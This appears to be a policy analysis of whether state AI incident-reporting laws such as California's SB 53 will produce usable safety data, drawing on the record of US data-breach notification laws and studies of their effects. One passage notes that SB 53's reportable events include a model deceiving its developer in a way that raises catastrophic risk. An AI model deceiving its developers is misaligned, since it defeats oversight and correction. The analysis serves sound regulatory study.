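# Would State-by-State AI Incident Reporting Laws Yield Usable Safety Information?

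## What incident reports are for and what makes them usable

In an incident report, a company tells a public body about a harmful or dangerous event. American airlines, nuclear plants, drug makers and hospitals have filed such reports for decades. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require similar reports from the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Congress has passed no equivalent, so anyone who wants a national picture of AI incidents will have to assemble it from the reports that states receive. The United States has handled data breaches in much the same way since 2003, and that record gives some idea of what to expect.

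A breach-notification law requires an organisation to tell people, and often a state office, that their personal data has been exposed. California passed the first in 2002, which took effect in 2003, and Alabama became the fiftieth state to pass one in 2018. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, written for an association of privacy professionals, calls the result "a nationwide rule — but with variations". There is still no comprehensive federal breach-notification law.

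California moved first on AI too. Its law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", a short list of grave events, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), traces the New York and Illinois laws to California's example. A Reuters explainer, *Do AI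 companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no federal system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

The case for incident reporting starts from the fact that a developer sees its own logs, user complaints and test results, while a regulator sees almost none of this. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, give the example of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned publicly in 2023 that AI might help people make biological weapons, while the internal studies behind the warning stayed private. A duty to report gives some of that knowledge to people who can count events across companies, look for shared causes and warn others who run similar systems. It also leaves the company less discretion than a periodic risk disclosure does, because an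 event triggers the report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid out the thinking behind SB 53, adds that reports can reveal harms that no regulator thought to list in advance. Getting the full benefit requires an open-ended duty to report, because a closed list of reportable events would miss some of these harms.

### Five tests of usable data

Incident reports are usable when they use comparable definitions, are reasonably complete, explain causes, and arrive in time. Someone must also be able to combine them and compare the number of incidents with the amount of activity that produced them.

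Definitions matter most when reports from different sources are combined. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), which put hospital errors on the American political agenda, held that data from different organisations cannot be aggregated unless all of them use consistent definitions. There is no settled definition of an AI incident yet. The EU's AI Act requires harm that has already happened for a "serious incident", whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also accepts near misses. A single national law does not guarantee a settled definition either. A 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still lacked one for a reportable incident four years after it passed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

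The trend in incident reports can also depend on what counts as one incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But three of the twelve described patterns across many users instead of single cases, and the 2025 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. If conversations are counted instead of entries, the same search shows at least a five-thousandfold rise.

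Incident data can be incomplete because a company doesn't notice an event, or because it notices and doesn't report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors raised 38.3% of incidents. Hospitals show how serious the second problem can be. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) estimates that their reporting systems catch 7–15% of harmful events. Colorado's state programme received 17 reports in its first two years; ten years later it was receiving more than 1,000, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. The increase is not good evidence that Colorado's hospitals had become that much more dangerous. Incomplete data can still show a trend if the missing share stays roughly constant, but that assumption is weakest in the first years of a new law, when companies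 are still working out what they have to report.

It is hard for an incident report to be both fast and detailed about causes. A flight recorder shows that an aircraft broke its altitude limit, but investigators learn why only from the crew or a later inquiry. The equivalent for an AI agent would be logs of what the user asked for, which tools and permissions the agent had, and what the company had changed since release. A company may need weeks to piece that together, and a regulator who might have to warn someone cannot wait that long. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines that run from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) suggests reporting in phases, with an early notice that the company later amends with its investigation's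 findings. The follow-up matters for learning because, if the law doesn't require it, the state gets prompt reports with very little information about causes.

Then there is the denominator. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of incidents mixes together at least three things, which can be written as a product:

reports = amount of use × harmful events per unit of use × share of events reported

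Suppose people run a model 10 million times in a year, two runs in every million end in a reportable event, and the company reports half of those events. Cal OES receives 10 reports. The next year it receives 20. The number could have doubled because people ran the model twice as often, because reportable events became twice as common per run, or because the company reported every event instead of half.

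| | Runs (millions) | Events per million runs | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 10 |
| Year 2: use doubled | 20 | 2 | 50% | 20 |
| Year 2: company began to report everything | 10 | 2 | 100% | 20 |
| Year 2: model became twice as dangerous | 10 | 4 | 50% | 20 |
| Year 2: use quadrupled, model became half as dangerous | 40 | 1 | 50% | 20 |

In the last row, the model has become safer per run, but the count has still doubled. An official who sees only the right-hand column cannot tell which row applies. For most kinds of AI harm, usage figures either do not exist or are not public, although a developer presumably knows how often people run its models and could include the number in a report.

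Very small counts are hard to interpret even with a good denominator. If a state expects two critical safety incidents in a typical year and they occur independently, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year in seven. For events this rare, officials will learn more from a detailed account of each one than from the total.

A company that reports one event to three states creates three records, and anyone who adds up the state totals will count the event three times unless the records share an identifier. The offices that receive the reports also need staff. The Institute of Medicine interviewed 13 states that collected hospital reports and found that few aggregated the data. The states blamed a lack of resources and reports that were inadequate and too variable.

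### Warning, blame and learning

A legislature may want incident reports to warn victims, to hold companies to account, or to help an industry and its regulators learn. These purposes conflict, and how much each test matters depends on which purpose the reports are meant to serve.

A warning goes to the person at risk, so it has to be quick and plain, and it should tell that person what to do. Someone who needs to freeze a credit card has little use for the root cause and no use for the national total. State legislatures wrote the data breach laws mainly to provide such warnings. According to Dempsey, the laws arose to alert consumers to identity theft and financial fraud, and their definitions of personal information follow from that purpose. Read strictly, even the broader definitions would not cover the theft of someone's entire search history. A tally of breach notices therefore counts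 events that might lead to identity theft, rather than security failures in general. Accountability was a secondary aim. *Notification of Data Security Breaches* (Schwartz and Janger, 2007) describes laws that also seek to punish the breached company through its reputation.

A reporting system meant for accountability has to name those involved, set a high threshold of harm, impose penalties and usually make reports public. Learning depends on candid reports, including reports of near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. People who expect a fine or a lawsuit have good reason not to volunteer reports of near misses. Wei and Heim conclude that systems with both goals are rare in practice. For hospitals, the Institute of Medicine recommended a mandatory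 system for death and serious harm and a separate, confidential and voluntary system for other incidents.

Aviation is the usual model for voluntary reporting. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes reporters' identities. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator may not use the reports for enforcement. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. Yet when the railway regulator copied the design, only 23 of some 800 railroad companies joined, so the design alone does not explain the success. The conflict between a duty to report and candour can also be reduced. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the EU's aviation rules, which make reporting mandatory but treat reporters non-punitively and require their identities to be removed.

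The stated aim of the AI laws is learning. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. But its provisions look more like those of an accountability system, with mandatory reporting, a high threshold for most events and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This mismatch is a reason to doubt that the reports will be candid, though the European aviation rules suggest that lawmakers could fix it without dropping the duty to report.

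### Two predictions about state laws

Congress can displace state laws on a subject by passing its own, which is called preemption. A federal floor would set minimum duties and let states require more, so AI incident reports from every state could share a common core while some states asked for extra information. A federal ceiling would forbid states to go further, so everyone would use the same form and no state could add a question that Congress had missed. Regan (2009) listed the controversy over preemption among the reasons Congress had not agreed on breach notification.

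Without a federal law, optimists expect individual states to try rules, other states to copy what works, and the laws to converge. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* treats California as both test bed and template because most large AI companies operate there and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. There is already some support for this view in New York, where the legislature replaced the incident threshold in an earlier version of its act, 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, with California's definition. States can also correct their own laws. Gailmard and colleagues consider California's breach law a model because legislators have amended it several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

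The pessimistic prediction is that state laws will diverge and companies will send each office as little as it will accept. Security breach laws also began with a Californian template. Bloomberg Law's *Improving Security Breach Notice Laws*, written 13 years after California passed its law, found that many of the nearly 100 laws, regulations and guidelines that followed around the world had used California's text as a blueprint. Even so, it found that approaches to assessing and responding to an incident had come to differ widely. About 30 of the American laws don't require notice when harm is unlikely, and Dempsey considers it "essentially impossible" to reconcile their wordings. He suspects that some companies respond by notifying whenever they are in doubt, and others by notifying only when the law clearly requires it. OpenAI and Google have cited the prospect of differing state laws to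 argue for federal preemption.

This prediction combines two claims that need separate evidence. Fragmentation comes from differences between laws, so a federal ceiling would eliminate it. Minimal reporting can occur under any law, including a single national one. Wei and Heim recount how car manufacturers, faced with unclear federal requirements to hand over documents on safety defects, denied that defects existed and gave the regulator misleading and confusing answers. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. New York's adoption of California's definition is therefore evidence against fragmentation, but it doesn't show whether companies will write anything informative under that definition.

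The evidence on these claims from data breaches includes the statutes, statistical studies of their effects, interviews and formal models of why companies disclose what they do, and audits of breach notices. For example, Bisogni's *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* analysed 445 notices from 2014 and raised concerns about underreporting and firms that play down the risk. Hospitals and other fields with divided reporting systems provide evidence on whether anyone manages to combine the data. The failed breach bills show how Congress handles the choice between a federal minimum that states can exceed and a federal standard that they can't. Direct evidence on AI is limited to SB 53's first year.

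AI incident reporting most resembles data breach reporting in the position of the reporting company. In both cases the company decides whether an event meets the trigger, the legal condition that makes it reportable, and writes the account knowing that a state attorney general may read it. The two differ more in scale. Breach laws bind almost any organisation that holds personal data, and researchers have thousands of breaches to study, whereas Brookings estimates that SB 53's duties for large developers reach five to eight companies. So few companies could easily agree on a common format, which is a reason for more optimism than the breach record suggests, but they will not produce enough reports for comparable statistics. They would also be hard to anonymise. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends protecting privacy with categories broad enough to hold a sufficient number of reports each,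 and with eight possible reporters hardly any category would qualify.

Data breaches also differ from AI incidents in that stolen customer records are fairly easy to recognise and the customers live in particular states. SB 53's list of events includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and the developer judges whether its own product has done this. Victims who receive a breach notice can complain if it is vague or late, but neither California nor New York requires AI incident reports to be made public.

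## What the fifty breach-notification laws require

Breach-notification laws share a basic design. When a business learns that an outsider has obtained personal information from it, it checks whether the law covers that kind of information and, in most states, whether the people affected are likely to be harmed. If the law applies, the business sends notices. States differ at each step, and these differences determine which breaches leave an official record and what people can learn from that record.

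*Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) compares the wording of all fifty statutes as they stood at the end of 2018. It finds that they look much alike, but that their small differences add up. Two surveys cover the laws as of early 2026. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, answers 50 standard questions about each law and treats the District of Columbia as a fifty-first state. The *US State Breach Notification Chart*, by IAPP, the association for which Dempsey wrote, summarises each law's trigger, deadlines and thresholds. The two surveys' counts sometimes differ by a state or two because sorting these laws into categories takes judgement.

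### What counts as a breach

Nearly every law covers a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or the details needed to get into a financial account. Hawaii's law covers only these, and Dempsey thinks it may be the narrowest. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 24 states whose laws cover medical information and 22 that cover biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, but only nine that cover paper records. California includes genetic data and the output of licence-plate readers. A fitness company that loses a file of customers' names and medical histories has had a breach in California but has nothing to report under Alaska's breach law.

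The laws also differ on what the intruder must have done. California requires notice when an unauthorised person has "acquired" the data. In Florida and New Jersey, unauthorised access is enough, and New York's law covers either access or acquisition. Ohio, Virginia and several others require both. The difference matters when an intruder has opened a customer database and the logs don't show whether they copied any of the data out.

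The laws agree most about encryption. Dempsey finds that all of them excuse notice for encrypted data, although Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reads Wyoming's law as doing so only indirectly, through its harm test. California withdraws the exception if the thief also took a key that could make the data readable. The exception makes sense for warning people, since nobody can commit fraud with unreadable files. But anyone using the notices to count security failures won't see the near misses in which an intruder copied files but couldn't read them.

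Dempsey counts about 30 laws with a risk-of-harm exemption, which is on the low side. The IAPP chart shows 41 states with some test of harm or misuse, counting laws that build harm into the definition of a breach and laws like New York's, which apply the test only to inadvertent exposures. The nine states without a test are California, Georgia, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Nevada, North Dakota, Tennessee and Texas.

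The tests differ in the kind of harm that matters. Arizona excuses notice if "substantial economic loss" is unlikely, which seems to exclude humiliation or blackmail over someone's medical records unless the victim loses money. The tests also differ in what a company must do when it doesn't know whether the data will be misused. In New Hampshire, a company must notify if it can't determine whether misuse is likely. In Vermont, it must notify unless it can establish that misuse is "not reasonably possible". In Idaho, it must notify only once an investigation finds that misuse has occurred or is reasonably likely. An inconclusive investigation therefore leads to a notice in Vermont and quite possibly to no notice in Idaho. Under Idaho's rule, a company that keeps poor logs may have to send fewer notices than one that keeps good logs.

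### Deadlines and SB 446

The IAPP chart lists 22 states that give companies a fixed number of days to tell residents about a breach: 30 days in six states, 45 in eleven and 60 in five. The other 28 use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay".

New York and Maine both require companies to give notice of a breach within 30 days, but the period starts later in Maine. New York counts from discovery of the breach and allows a delay only for law enforcement needs, while Maine starts counting once the company knows about the breach and has identified its scope. A company that takes three months to identify the scope before giving notice would be two months late in New York but could still be on time in Maine.

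California had no fixed deadline until SB 446, which was signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. (It amends the breach law and is unrelated to SB 53, the AI law.) The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), requires companies to tell residents within 30 calendar days of discovery. It allows them more time when needed to determine the scope of the breach or restore their systems, so the deadline is softer than New York's. It could still make notices much faster. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which supported the bill, found that only about 10% of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day limit. That calculation appears to start from the date of the breach instead of the date of discovery, so the true share was probably higher.

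SB 446 also sets a deadline for notifying the state. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies have had to notify California's attorney general of larger breaches since 2012, but with no time limit. They now have 15 days after they notify residents. In Texas, a company must notify the attorney general within 30 days of determining that a breach occurred. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 768* cut that period from 60 days in 2023. Vermont requires notice within 14 business days of discovery, while Oklahoma allows up to 60 days after residents are notified. Because the deadlines differ, the date on which a state receives a notice partly reflects which state's law applies.

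### What companies must write

California prescribes the layout of the letter to residents, down to the type size. The letter must be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and use headings that include "What Happened?" and "What We Are Doing". The statute requires less information than this layout suggests. The company must give its contact details and list the types of information involved. It must also give the date and "a general description of the breach incident", but only if it can determine these when it writes. It doesn't have to say how many people the breach affected, or send a correction once an investigation has found the cause. It can also choose whether to describe any steps it has taken to protect people, even though the "What We Are Doing" heading is compulsory.

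Other states' rules for the letter range from prescribing no content, as in Alaska, to prohibiting certain details. In Massachusetts, the letter must not describe the nature of the breach or give the number of residents affected, according to *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, a survey by the law firm Keller and Heckman from the mid-2010s, when 47 states had such laws. Those facts go in the filing to the state instead.

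Filings to state offices can be more useful than the letters, though they vary just as much. The Texas statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 521.053*, requires an online form with a detailed description of the breach, the number of Texans affected, the number who have received a notice, and the measures the company has taken and plans to take. Florida requires a synopsis and the number of people affected, and can demand the forensic report. California requires a sample copy of the letter. When Keller and Heckman compiled their survey, Hawaii, Indiana and Iowa required a filing but didn't specify its contents.

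### Which states hear about a breach

Most states require a filing only above a certain number of affected residents. The IAPP chart gives these thresholds for companies:

| Residents affected before a company must tell a state office | States | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Connecticut, Indiana, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, Vermont, Virginia | 14 |
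| About 250 | North Dakota, Oregon, South Dakota, Texas | 4 |
| About 500 | California, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Iowa, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Utah, Washington | 11 |
| About 1,000 | Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, Hawaii, Missouri, New Mexico, South Carolina | 7 |
| Only if the company uses the harm exemption | Alaska | 1 |
| No duty | Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nevada, Ohio, Tennessee, West Virginia, Wisconsin, Wyoming | 13 |

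The number of states that receive a filing therefore depends on where the affected people live. When a company exposes the data of 10,000 people, 14 states receive a filing if 200 of those people live in each of the fifty states, one does if they all live in Texas, and none does if they all live in Ohio.

Filings aren't always public either. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts only 21 states with a searchable public portal. Texas must post a list of the filings it receives, but the attorney general has to remove an entry within a year unless the same company reports another breach, so anyone tracking trends has to save copies. Alaska's law keeps filings confidential. Forty-two laws exempt financial institutions, at least in part, if they comply with a federal financial privacy law, and the federal regulators who receive banks' reports don't publish them.

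The portals that do exist overlap. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* traced 8,019 published state and federal filings to 4,080 separate breaches. Counting each filing as a separate breach would have nearly doubled the total.

### One breach in five states

Suppose thieves copy unencrypted names and Social Security numbers from a company's files, affecting 600 residents in each of California, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Kansas. The company accepts that harm is likely, so it must write to all 3,000 people.

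| State | State must hear if the breach affects | Official record | Does the law require the number affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | more than 500 | copy of the letter | no |
| Texas | 250 or more | online form | yes |
| Florida | 500 or more | written notice | yes |
| Arizona | more than 1,000 | none | – |
| Kansas | no duty | none | – |

Three states receive a record of the breach. The legally required numbers in those records add up to 1,200 people, 40% of the true figure. Texas and Florida each ask only about their own residents, so neither filing has to mention that the breach extended to other states.

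Now suppose that the police recover the only copy of the data and the company concludes that harm is unlikely. California and Texas have no exemption, so the company must still send letters to their 1,200 residents, but it need not notify the other 1,800 people. Florida still gets a record, because companies must report breaches to the state based on their size, and a company that relies on the exemption must send the state its written reasoning. As a result, 60% fewer people receive a warning, while the same number of states have a record.

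That result comes from the choice of states. If the breach affected 600 people in every state, 29 states would ordinarily receive a filing. If the company's finding of no likely harm satisfied every state's test, the number would fall to about ten. Five of those have no harm test: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, North Dakota and Texas. The others, Florida, New York, South Dakota, Vermont and Alaska, require the company to report the breach to the state even if it doesn't have to notify residents. In the remaining states, the duty to file generally depends on the duty to notify residents, so the company's judgement that harm is unlikely removes both. A national tally of breaches therefore partly reflects which breaches companies considered harmful.

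The AI laws should avoid part of this problem. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by the event, not by the number of Californians affected, so a single incident won't fall below several state thresholds. But the developer still judges whether a model's deception raises catastrophic risk, which works much like a harm test.

### ChoicePoint and the strictest rule

One state's law can protect people in other states if companies apply it everywhere. The best-known example is ChoicePoint, a Georgia data broker. In February 2005 it told about 35,000 Californians by letter that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained their personal records. California was then the only state with a breach-notification law in force. The letters made national news, attorneys general in other states demanded the same notice for their residents, and within days ChoicePoint agreed to notify roughly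 110,000 people elsewhere. Other legislatures began passing breach laws the same year.

The ChoicePoint case is good evidence that a single state can force a disclosure with national effects. It is weaker evidence that companies voluntarily follow the strictest state's rule, since ChoicePoint first notified Californians and extended the notice to others under pressure. The case also produced warnings rather than data, because California's law didn't yet require companies to report anything to the attorney general. The public learned about the scale of the breach from the company and the press.

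Twenty years later, a company could treat everyone mostly alike. The Texas statute requires notice to "any individual" whose data an intruder took, not just to Texans, and lets the company notify residents of other states with breach laws under either their own state's law or the Texas one. A company could forgo every harm exemption, meet the shortest deadline and write to everyone. It still couldn't send everyone the same letter, because California requires a general description of the incident if the company can give one and Massachusetts forbids it. Writing to everyone also wouldn't complete the official record. In the five-state example, the company wrote to all 1,200 people in Arizona and Kansas, but neither state received a filing.

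The statutes don't show how many companies behave this way. Dempsey can only presume that the commercial services that send out notices find some middle ground between a uniform approach and tailoring to each state. In most states, no one can directly count how often companies use the harm exemption, because using it leaves no public record. Statutory text can also differ from what officials ask for. Connecticut's statute listed no required content when Keller and Heckman surveyed it, but the attorney general's website listed the date of the breach and the number of residents affected as items to report. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse survey excludes court decisions and guidance of this kind, so it may overstate how much some states differ in practice. Finding out whether the resulting notices are informative would require auditing them.

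### Convergence and drift

The oldest parts of the breach laws have largely converged, as the optimists predicted. Nearly all states share a core definition of personal information and make an exception for encrypted data. More states also require a filing now than a decade ago.

For newer provisions, a comparison of Keller and Heckman's survey with the 2026 counts points the other way. Suppose that *k* out of *n* jurisdictions have a certain rule. If one picks two jurisdictions at random, the chance that one has the rule and the other doesn't is

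2*k*(*n* − *k*) / *n*(*n* − 1)

This is zero when nobody or everybody has the rule and highest when half of them do.

| Provision | Mid-2010s (of 48) | 2026 (of 51) | Chance that two jurisdictions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must tell a state office | 21 | 36 | 50% → 42% |
| Deadline in days for telling residents | 5 | 22 | 19% → 50% |
| Biometric data covered | 5 | 22 | 19% → 50% |
| Medical information covered | 8 | 24 | 28% → 51% |

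The surveys didn't classify the laws in exactly the same way, so the percentages are approximate, but the changes are large. In the mid-2010s few states had adopted these three newer provisions, so most state laws were alike on them. Now the states are split almost evenly. Each adoption probably improved that state's law, but it also made the state's breaches harder to compare with those of its neighbours.

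State breach laws still differ more than twenty years after California's took effect. By the time the slower states adopt one amendment, the faster ones have usually adopted another. Where the laws appear to agree on filings, their thresholds still range from a single resident to more than 1,000. These differences may shrink as provisions now in force in about half the states spread to the rest.

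New York's use of California's definition may not keep the two states' AI laws comparable. The breach laws also kept most of their Californian template, but they became hard to compare because states amended different provisions at different times.

The amendments have also tended to help people who need a warning more than people who study the causes of breaches. In May 2026, the Workplace Privacy Report (2026), a law firm's blog, described two pending breach bills. Others had already failed in Connecticut, Hawaii and Oklahoma. New Jersey's bill would require a staffed toll-free number for questions and six months of access to credit reports. New York's would require companies that were the source of a breach to offer a year of free identity-theft services. As the blog describes them, neither bill would require a company to explain how the breach happened.

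## What statistical studies of breach laws found

The states passed their breach laws over fifteen years, so for most of that time researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't. Most of the resulting studies test whether the laws reduced identity theft, the harm legislatures had in mind. Others use the records that the laws created to estimate how often breaches happen. The answer to one question is little guide to the other, because a law can make companies more careful without leaving useful records, or fill a public register without changing how companies behave.

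### Comparing states before and after a law

The basic method, difference in differences, subtracts the change in a state that didn't adopt a law from the change in a state that did. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) illustrates it with Colorado, which adopted a law, and New Mexico, which had none. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 while New Mexico's rose by 4.5, so the estimated effect of the law is 8 fewer reports per 100,000 people. Because states adopted laws in different years, researchers can repeat this comparison many times and average the results.

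The calculation assumes that, without a law, thefts in Colorado would have changed as they did in New Mexico. It also assumes that Colorado's law had no effect in New Mexico, which is doubtful when companies notify people nationwide, as ChoicePoint eventually did. If a law cuts thefts by 10% in the state that passes it and by 6% elsewhere, the comparison will show a fall of only about 4%. The problem gets worse with each new law. Bisogni and Asghari (2020) calculate in *More Than a Suspect* that states with breach laws contained about a third of American firms in 2005 and 84% in 2008. A state that passed its law in 2009 was mostly regulating companies that already had to send notices in another state.

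This problem probably rules out similar studies of AI laws. If the large developers follow the same safety practices everywhere, no state can serve as a comparison unaffected by the laws.

Breach laws also change which breaches get reported. When Australia replaced voluntary breach reporting with a mandatory scheme, notifications rose by 712% in a year, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023). Breaches surely didn't become eight times as common, so judging the law by the number of reported breaches would wrongly suggest that it had greatly increased them.

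### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, avoided that trap by counting identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which people could make whether or not their state had a breach law. They obtained monthly figures through a freedom of information request and grouped them into half-years from 2002 to 2009. Fifty states over 16 half-years gave them 800 observations, to which they fitted a model of this form:

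log(identity theft reports) = *β* × (law in force) + controls + state effect + period effect + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a national news story. The controls include income, unemployment, laws that let people freeze their credit, and complaints about other kinds of fraud. The coefficient *β* then measures the change that coincided with a breach law. The published estimate is an average fall of 6.1%.

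That figure deserves some caution because it has varied with the version of the paper and the measure used. In a draft, Romanosky and colleagues put the fall at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they used reports per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the estimate was about 4% and only marginally significant. Earlier versions found a smaller effect or none. The version presented at a 2008 workshop found "no statistically significant effect", according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, and the security writer Bruce Schneier described an estimate of about 2% from data up to 2007. The extra years of data in later versions may explain the increase.

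The draft addresses several obvious objections. States with more identity theft didn't adopt laws earlier or pass them faster, as they might have if rising theft had prompted the laws, which would have made the comparison misleading. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and a page-three newspaper story. Breach notices might also prompt more people to report thefts, which would hide some of the benefit. The result held when the model accounted for how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft, and when it gave weight to each state's trade with other states, a rough correction for thefts that cross state lines.

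The 6.1% estimate may be too high. The FTC figures cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets and dishonest relatives, while breach laws should affect only thefts that start with a company's data. According to the published paper, breaches cause up to 35% of identity thefts with a known cause. If that share applies to all thefts, a 6.1% overall fall means the laws cut breach-related theft by about 17%. Bisogni and Asghari cite a consumer survey that puts the share at 11%, which would require a fall of about 55%. That seems far too large. The draft notes that fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring, so companies would have had to improve their security a great deal to produce such a fall.

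Bisogni and Asghari examined a longer period, 2005 to 2017, and found a smaller effect. They first tried difference in differences but rejected it because states with and without laws hadn't been following parallel trends. Their preferred model gives each state its own baseline but pulls the baselines towards a common average, so a few unusual states can't dominate the result. Using this model, they estimated a 2.5% fall in identity theft, give or take 3 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. They suggest their estimate is smaller than the 2011 one partly because large companies had already applied the early laws everywhere.

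Kesari's study extends the data to 2020 and estimates the effects of individual rules. It compares each state that adopted a rule with a weighted average of states without the rule, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the state's theft rates before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between the state and that average after adoption.

| Rule | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
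|---|---|
| Company must notify residents (the basic law) | −5.6% |
| Company must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling residents | −9.3% |
| Residents can sue | −3.4% |
| Encryption doesn't excuse notice if the thief took the key | −11.5% |
| No risk-of-harm exemption | +4.9% |

I would not choose between rules on the strength of this table.

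The results have no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. The largest effect is for one of the narrowest rules, which matters only when a thief takes both the encrypted data and the key. This suggests that something else was reducing theft in the same states. The deadline estimate has the poorest average match between real and artificial states. The analysis leaves out California's original law because the data cover too few years before it.

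The last row is the strangest because it suggests that identity theft rises when companies can't excuse themselves from giving notice. Kesari doubts that the missing exemption directly causes thefts. One possible explanation is that a company has to investigate a breach before it can claim the exemption, and companies that are able to investigate tend to have better security.

Other researchers disagree with these results. According to Kesari, Sullivan and Maniff ran an ordinary regression on data up to 2015 and found that harm exemptions, encryption rules and deadlines were all associated with more identity theft, the opposite of his findings. Greenwood and Vaaler found that the laws reduced neither reported breaches nor identity theft. Kesari, like Sullivan and Maniff, found that theft falls where companies must also notify regulators and credit agencies, or where residents can sue. Together,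 the studies suggest that the basic duty to notify has a small benefit, perhaps between zero and 6%, but they do not settle whether most individual rules help.

None of these studies measured what companies spent on security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) explains the theory that companies required to disclose breaches will spend more on preventing them to protect their reputation and sales, but it calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". The financial penalty for disclosure seems modest. Romanosky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. They also note that the retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of 47 million customer records, then reported a 47% rise in quarterly profits a year later.

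### More known breaches without fewer thefts

Bisogni and Asghari also applied their model to the number of breaches in two public lists. After a state passed a breach law, known breaches rose by 11%, plus or minus 12 points. Where the attorney general published the notices, known breaches rose by a further 28%, also plus or minus 12 points. Publication had no clear effect on identity theft. The simplest reading is that publication revealed breaches that would otherwise have been missing from the lists, without changing how many took place.

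California's first breach law may have made companies more careful, but the state kept no register of breaches that anyone could check for the effect.

When a law both reduces breaches and improves reporting, the first effect lowers the count of public breaches and the second raises it. For example, if a law reduces breaches from 100 to 90 a year and raises the share that becomes public from 50% to 64%, the public count rises from 50 to about 58. This makes the law appear to have failed even though it reduced breaches.

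Publication may also discourage companies from reporting. Dutch companies reported 20,881 breaches to their regulator in 2018, while the main list for the whole United States recorded 1,244. Bisogni and Asghari point out that European regulators can impose much larger fines and didn't publish the reports, so companies had good reason to report when in doubt. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Dutch figure includes every report to the regulator and the American one includes only breaches that became public. Still, it gives some support to keeping AI incident reports confidential, provided that the penalty for not reporting is large enough to influence companies.

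### Attacks that companies kept quiet

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that listed companies had disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was discovered, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed attack.

The study infers that managers disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, which would widen the gap even if the attacks were equally bad. The sample also can't include attacks that nobody discovered, which may well be less serious than those that came out. The study therefore gives good reason to believe that companies hide attacks, but it can't establish how many.

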